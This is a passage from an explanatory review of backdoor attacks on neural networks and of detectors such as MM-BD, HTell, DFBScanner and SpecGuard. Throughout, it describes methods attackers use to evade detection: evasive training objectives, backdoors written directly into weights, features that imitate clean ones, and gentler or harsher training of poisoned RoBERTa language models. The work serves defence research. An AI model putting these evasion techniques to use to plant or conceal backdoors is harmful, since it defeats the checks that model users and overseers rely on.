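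But 642 minutes is less than 11 hours, and the experiments ran on a gaming graphics card. Evasive training would take longer for models with more classes. MM-BD took 18.5 times as long on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, as on CIFAR-10. If evasive training slowed down by the same factor, one pass would take more than eight days. That delay might deter a casual attacker, but not a well-funded one.

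The attacker also has to train the model only once, and many people may then download it. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) make this point in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, calling training "just a one-time cost" for an attacker. They add that an attacker may be satisfied once the backdoor works often enough, and will then care more about avoiding detection than about a few extra points of attack success.

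Some attacks evade MM-BD without a compute-intensive search. MM-BD missed almost all the backdoors that Yu and colleagues wrote directly into the weights of trained models. Planting one took about 11 milliseconds, while MM-BD needed 29 to 59 seconds to inspect each model. The attack modifies a path of neurons from the input layer to the output layer. MM-BD's search starts from random noise and may never activate that path, in which case it would miss the backdoor no matter how large the margin is.

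The loss of accuracy and attack success also varies. Yu and colleagues tested two ways of evading HTell, their random-probing detector. One penalises differences between classes in the final layer's weights and constants during training. The other is the attack that freezes a clean model's final layers. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, which shares several authors with the HTell paper, tested the same two methods against DFBScanner, its detector for unusual final-layer weights. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

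| Evasion method | Detector | Dataset | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Models detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar final-layer weights | DFBScanner | CIFAR-10 | −1.4 | −2.7 | 65% |
| Similar final-layer weights | DFBScanner | GTSRB | −1.2 | −2.2 | 57% |
| Similar final-layer weights | HTell | CIFAR-10 | −1.4 | −2.2 | 54% |
| Similar final-layer weights | HTell | GTSRB | −1.2 | −2.6 | 39% |
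| Frozen clean layers | DFBScanner | CIFAR-10 | −2.7 | −9.4 | 12% |
| Frozen clean layers | DFBScanner | GTSRB | −2.3 | −7.9 | 3% |
| Frozen clean layers | HTell | CIFAR-10 | −0.2 | +0.5 | 11% |
| Frozen clean layers | HTell | GTSRB | −0.9 | +0.5 | 5% |

Freezing the final layers lowered attack success by eight or nine points in the DFBScanner tests but did not lower it in the HTell tests. The loss evidently depends on how the attacker trains the model. Researchers who test their own detector have little reason to look for the way around it that sacrifices the least, so a determined attacker may lose less than they report. The same may be true of the two or three points of accuracy lost in the MM-BD tests.

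Defenders can also respond. Yu and colleagues fed HTell's random vectors into the network one block earlier, which raised detection of the models with similar final-layer weights from 54% to 79% on CIFAR-10 and from 39% to 69% on GTSRB.

### Disabling a backdoor after its margin is hidden

Wang and colleagues could still defend the models trained to lower the target's maximum margin by capping the neurons' activations, as they had done with ordinary backdoors. Capping reduced the average attack success rate to 2.3%, with an average clean accuracy of 85.8%. They report no such test for the model in which the other classes' margins were raised too.

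These backdoors apparently still relied on unusually large activations, even though the large margin was gone. With the chessboard trigger, by contrast, MM-BD usually detected the backdoor on CIFAR-10, but capping barely weakened it. A large margin and large activations are therefore separate symptoms of a backdoor, and an attacker can remove one without the other. The attacker in this experiment was trying to evade only MM-BD, so the experiment did not test whether capping would withstand an attacker who prepared for it.

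Capping does not depend on a correct result from MM-BD, so a defender could cap a suspicious model's activations without first proving that it has a backdoor. The defender would need some clean images, and the model might lose some accuracy. Capping also disabled the backdoors in the ten CIFAR-10 models in which every class was a target, which MM-BD's standard test cannot assess. Their average attack success rate fell to 1.7%, with a clean accuracy of 89.3%.

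The success rate after capping measures only the original trigger, so a low rate does not prove that the backdoor is gone. Abad and colleagues found that alternative triggers can keep working after a repair stops the original one. Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor completely without harming normal performance is an unsolved problem. The repairs in their programme reduced the threat, but defenders could not be certain that no part of the backdoor remained.

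### Triggers that imitate clean features

Some attackers train the classifier to give triggered and clean images similar internal features, which can hide the margin even if the attacker doesn't know about MM-BD. The Bypassing attack dates from 2020, two years before *MM-BD*. It trains the classifier alongside a second network that is trained to distinguish triggered images from clean ones by their internal features, and the classifier learns to prevent this.

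The classifier's last layers compute the logits from internal features alone, so two images with the same features have the same margins. The model still has to classify a triggered cat as a deer, and the easiest way to do that with ordinary-looking features is to give the cat the features of a real deer. Its margin will then be about the same as a real deer's. This removes the separate, unusually strong trigger signal that normally makes the target class stand out, but it does not limit the margin on every possible input.

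Yang and colleagues ran the Bypassing attack on ten CIFAR-10 models with a patch backdoor. MM-BD detected none of them in any run, but it detected 40% with CSO.

They also tested DRUPE, which attacks an encoder, the part of a network that turns images into features. Classifiers that other developers train on top of the encoder inherit the backdoor. Triggered images often have unusual features that cluster tightly, and DRUPE spreads these features out and mixes them with those of clean images. MM-BD detected 4% of these attacks, and CSO raised this to 60%. The test used only a few models, but Yu and colleagues got a similar result for MM-BD when they trained traffic-sign classifiers on DRUPE encoders, where it detected 1 of 30. On photographs of house numbers, it detected 3 of 30 backdoored classifiers and flagged 6 of 30 clean ones, so being flagged was not evidence of a backdoor.

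CSO's partial success is somewhat surprising, because it could not detect a trigger whose features perfectly imitated those of the target class. The imitation was probably imperfect, leaving some trigger features outside the ones that CSO penalises. HTell also detected all 60 DRUPE classifiers in Yu and colleagues' tests. The final layers of these classifiers still favoured the target class, although MM-BD's search rarely revealed this bias.

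### Signals that are harder to hide

A signal is harder to hide when it is closely tied to the behaviour the attacker wants. *SpecGuard* (2026) uses such a signal in language models. To save time, many systems have a small draft model propose the next words, which a large model accepts or rejects. A trigger makes a backdoored large model depart from the draft model's predictions, so the large model accepts fewer of the proposed words.

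*SpecGuard* also tested an attacker who knows the draft model and trains the backdoored model to accept more of its proposals. With a light penalty, the backdoor remained fully effective, but the detector's AUROC was still 0.920. Stronger penalties pushed detection towards chance, but the attack success rate fell to 23%, then 6%, and finally zero, because the model cannot write the unusual text the attacker wants and also write what the draft model is likely to propose.

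*Probe before You Talk* (2025) reports the same conflict for its language-model detector. The attacker in its test penalised differences between the backdoored model's output on triggered prompts and a clean model's output. A small penalty left the attack detectable, while a large one helped it evade detection but greatly reduced its success.

An image classifier's margin is easier to disguise than a language model's output, because the attacker only needs the target class to have the highest logit. If the backdoor makes the classifier label triggered cat images as deer, reducing the deer logit's lead from 50 to 5 doesn't change any of those labels. A language model's backdoor no longer works if its triggered output matches a clean model's.

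Some internal signals are also hard to remove. *Assimilation Matters* (2025) detects backdoors in models that connect images with text by looking for samples whose internal features become unusually similar. It tested its detector against an attacker who penalised that similarity during training, with 75 backdoored models at each penalty strength. The attacks still succeeded more than 97.5% of the time, and the detector caught 97.5% of the models at one of the penalty strengths. This is only one failed attempt to hide the signal, and a different training objective might succeed.

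No detector can be expected to catch every backdoor. Yan and colleagues cite theoretical work proving that, under specific assumptions, some backdoors are infeasible to detect.

### Gentler and harsher training

An attacker may not need a special training objective. Yan and colleagues tested whether changing the intensity of training was enough to evade backdoor detectors for language models. They planted backdoors in RoBERTa models that classified film reviews or hate speech, using a rare word, a sentence or an unusual sentence structure as the trigger. Their baseline was moderate training with typical settings. Gentler training used less poisoned data and smaller updates, and stopped once the trigger worked 70% of the time. Harsher training used larger updates and continued long after the model had learned the trigger.

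The experiments used three detectors, two that reconstruct triggers and one that learns to recognise backdoored models from statistics of their weights. On a standard benchmark, these had caught 69% to 81% of backdoored models. Gentler and harsher training each made the backdoor harder to detect in 12 of the 18 combinations of two tasks, three triggers and three detectors. In the worst case, the weight-based detector's accuracy on hate-speech models fell from 100% to 0%.

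Gentler and harsher training defeated detectors for different reasons. In models with a sentence trigger, Yan and colleagues found that the cross-entropy loss at the real trigger was about 0.6 after moderate training and 5.0 after gentler training, so a detector could find the gentler model's trigger and still reject it as too weak. Harsher training removed most of the gradient information around the trigger, which left little to guide a search there. It also changed the weights so much that they no longer resembled those of the backdoored models the weight-based detector was trained on.

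None of the three detectors measures maximum margins, but both problems could affect MM-BD. Gentler training should reduce the target class's margin, as a low poisoning rate can. Under the overfitting account, harsher training should increase the margin, which would help MM-BD, but it might also make the peak so narrow that gradient ascent from random noise misses it. Someone could test this by training the same image backdoor at several intensities and running MM-BD with different numbers of starting points.

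Yan and colleagues suggest developing detectors on backdoored models trained at several intensities. This would suit detectors that are trained or tuned on other models. The standard version of MM-BD is neither, so such models could only help choose its threshold or improve its search.
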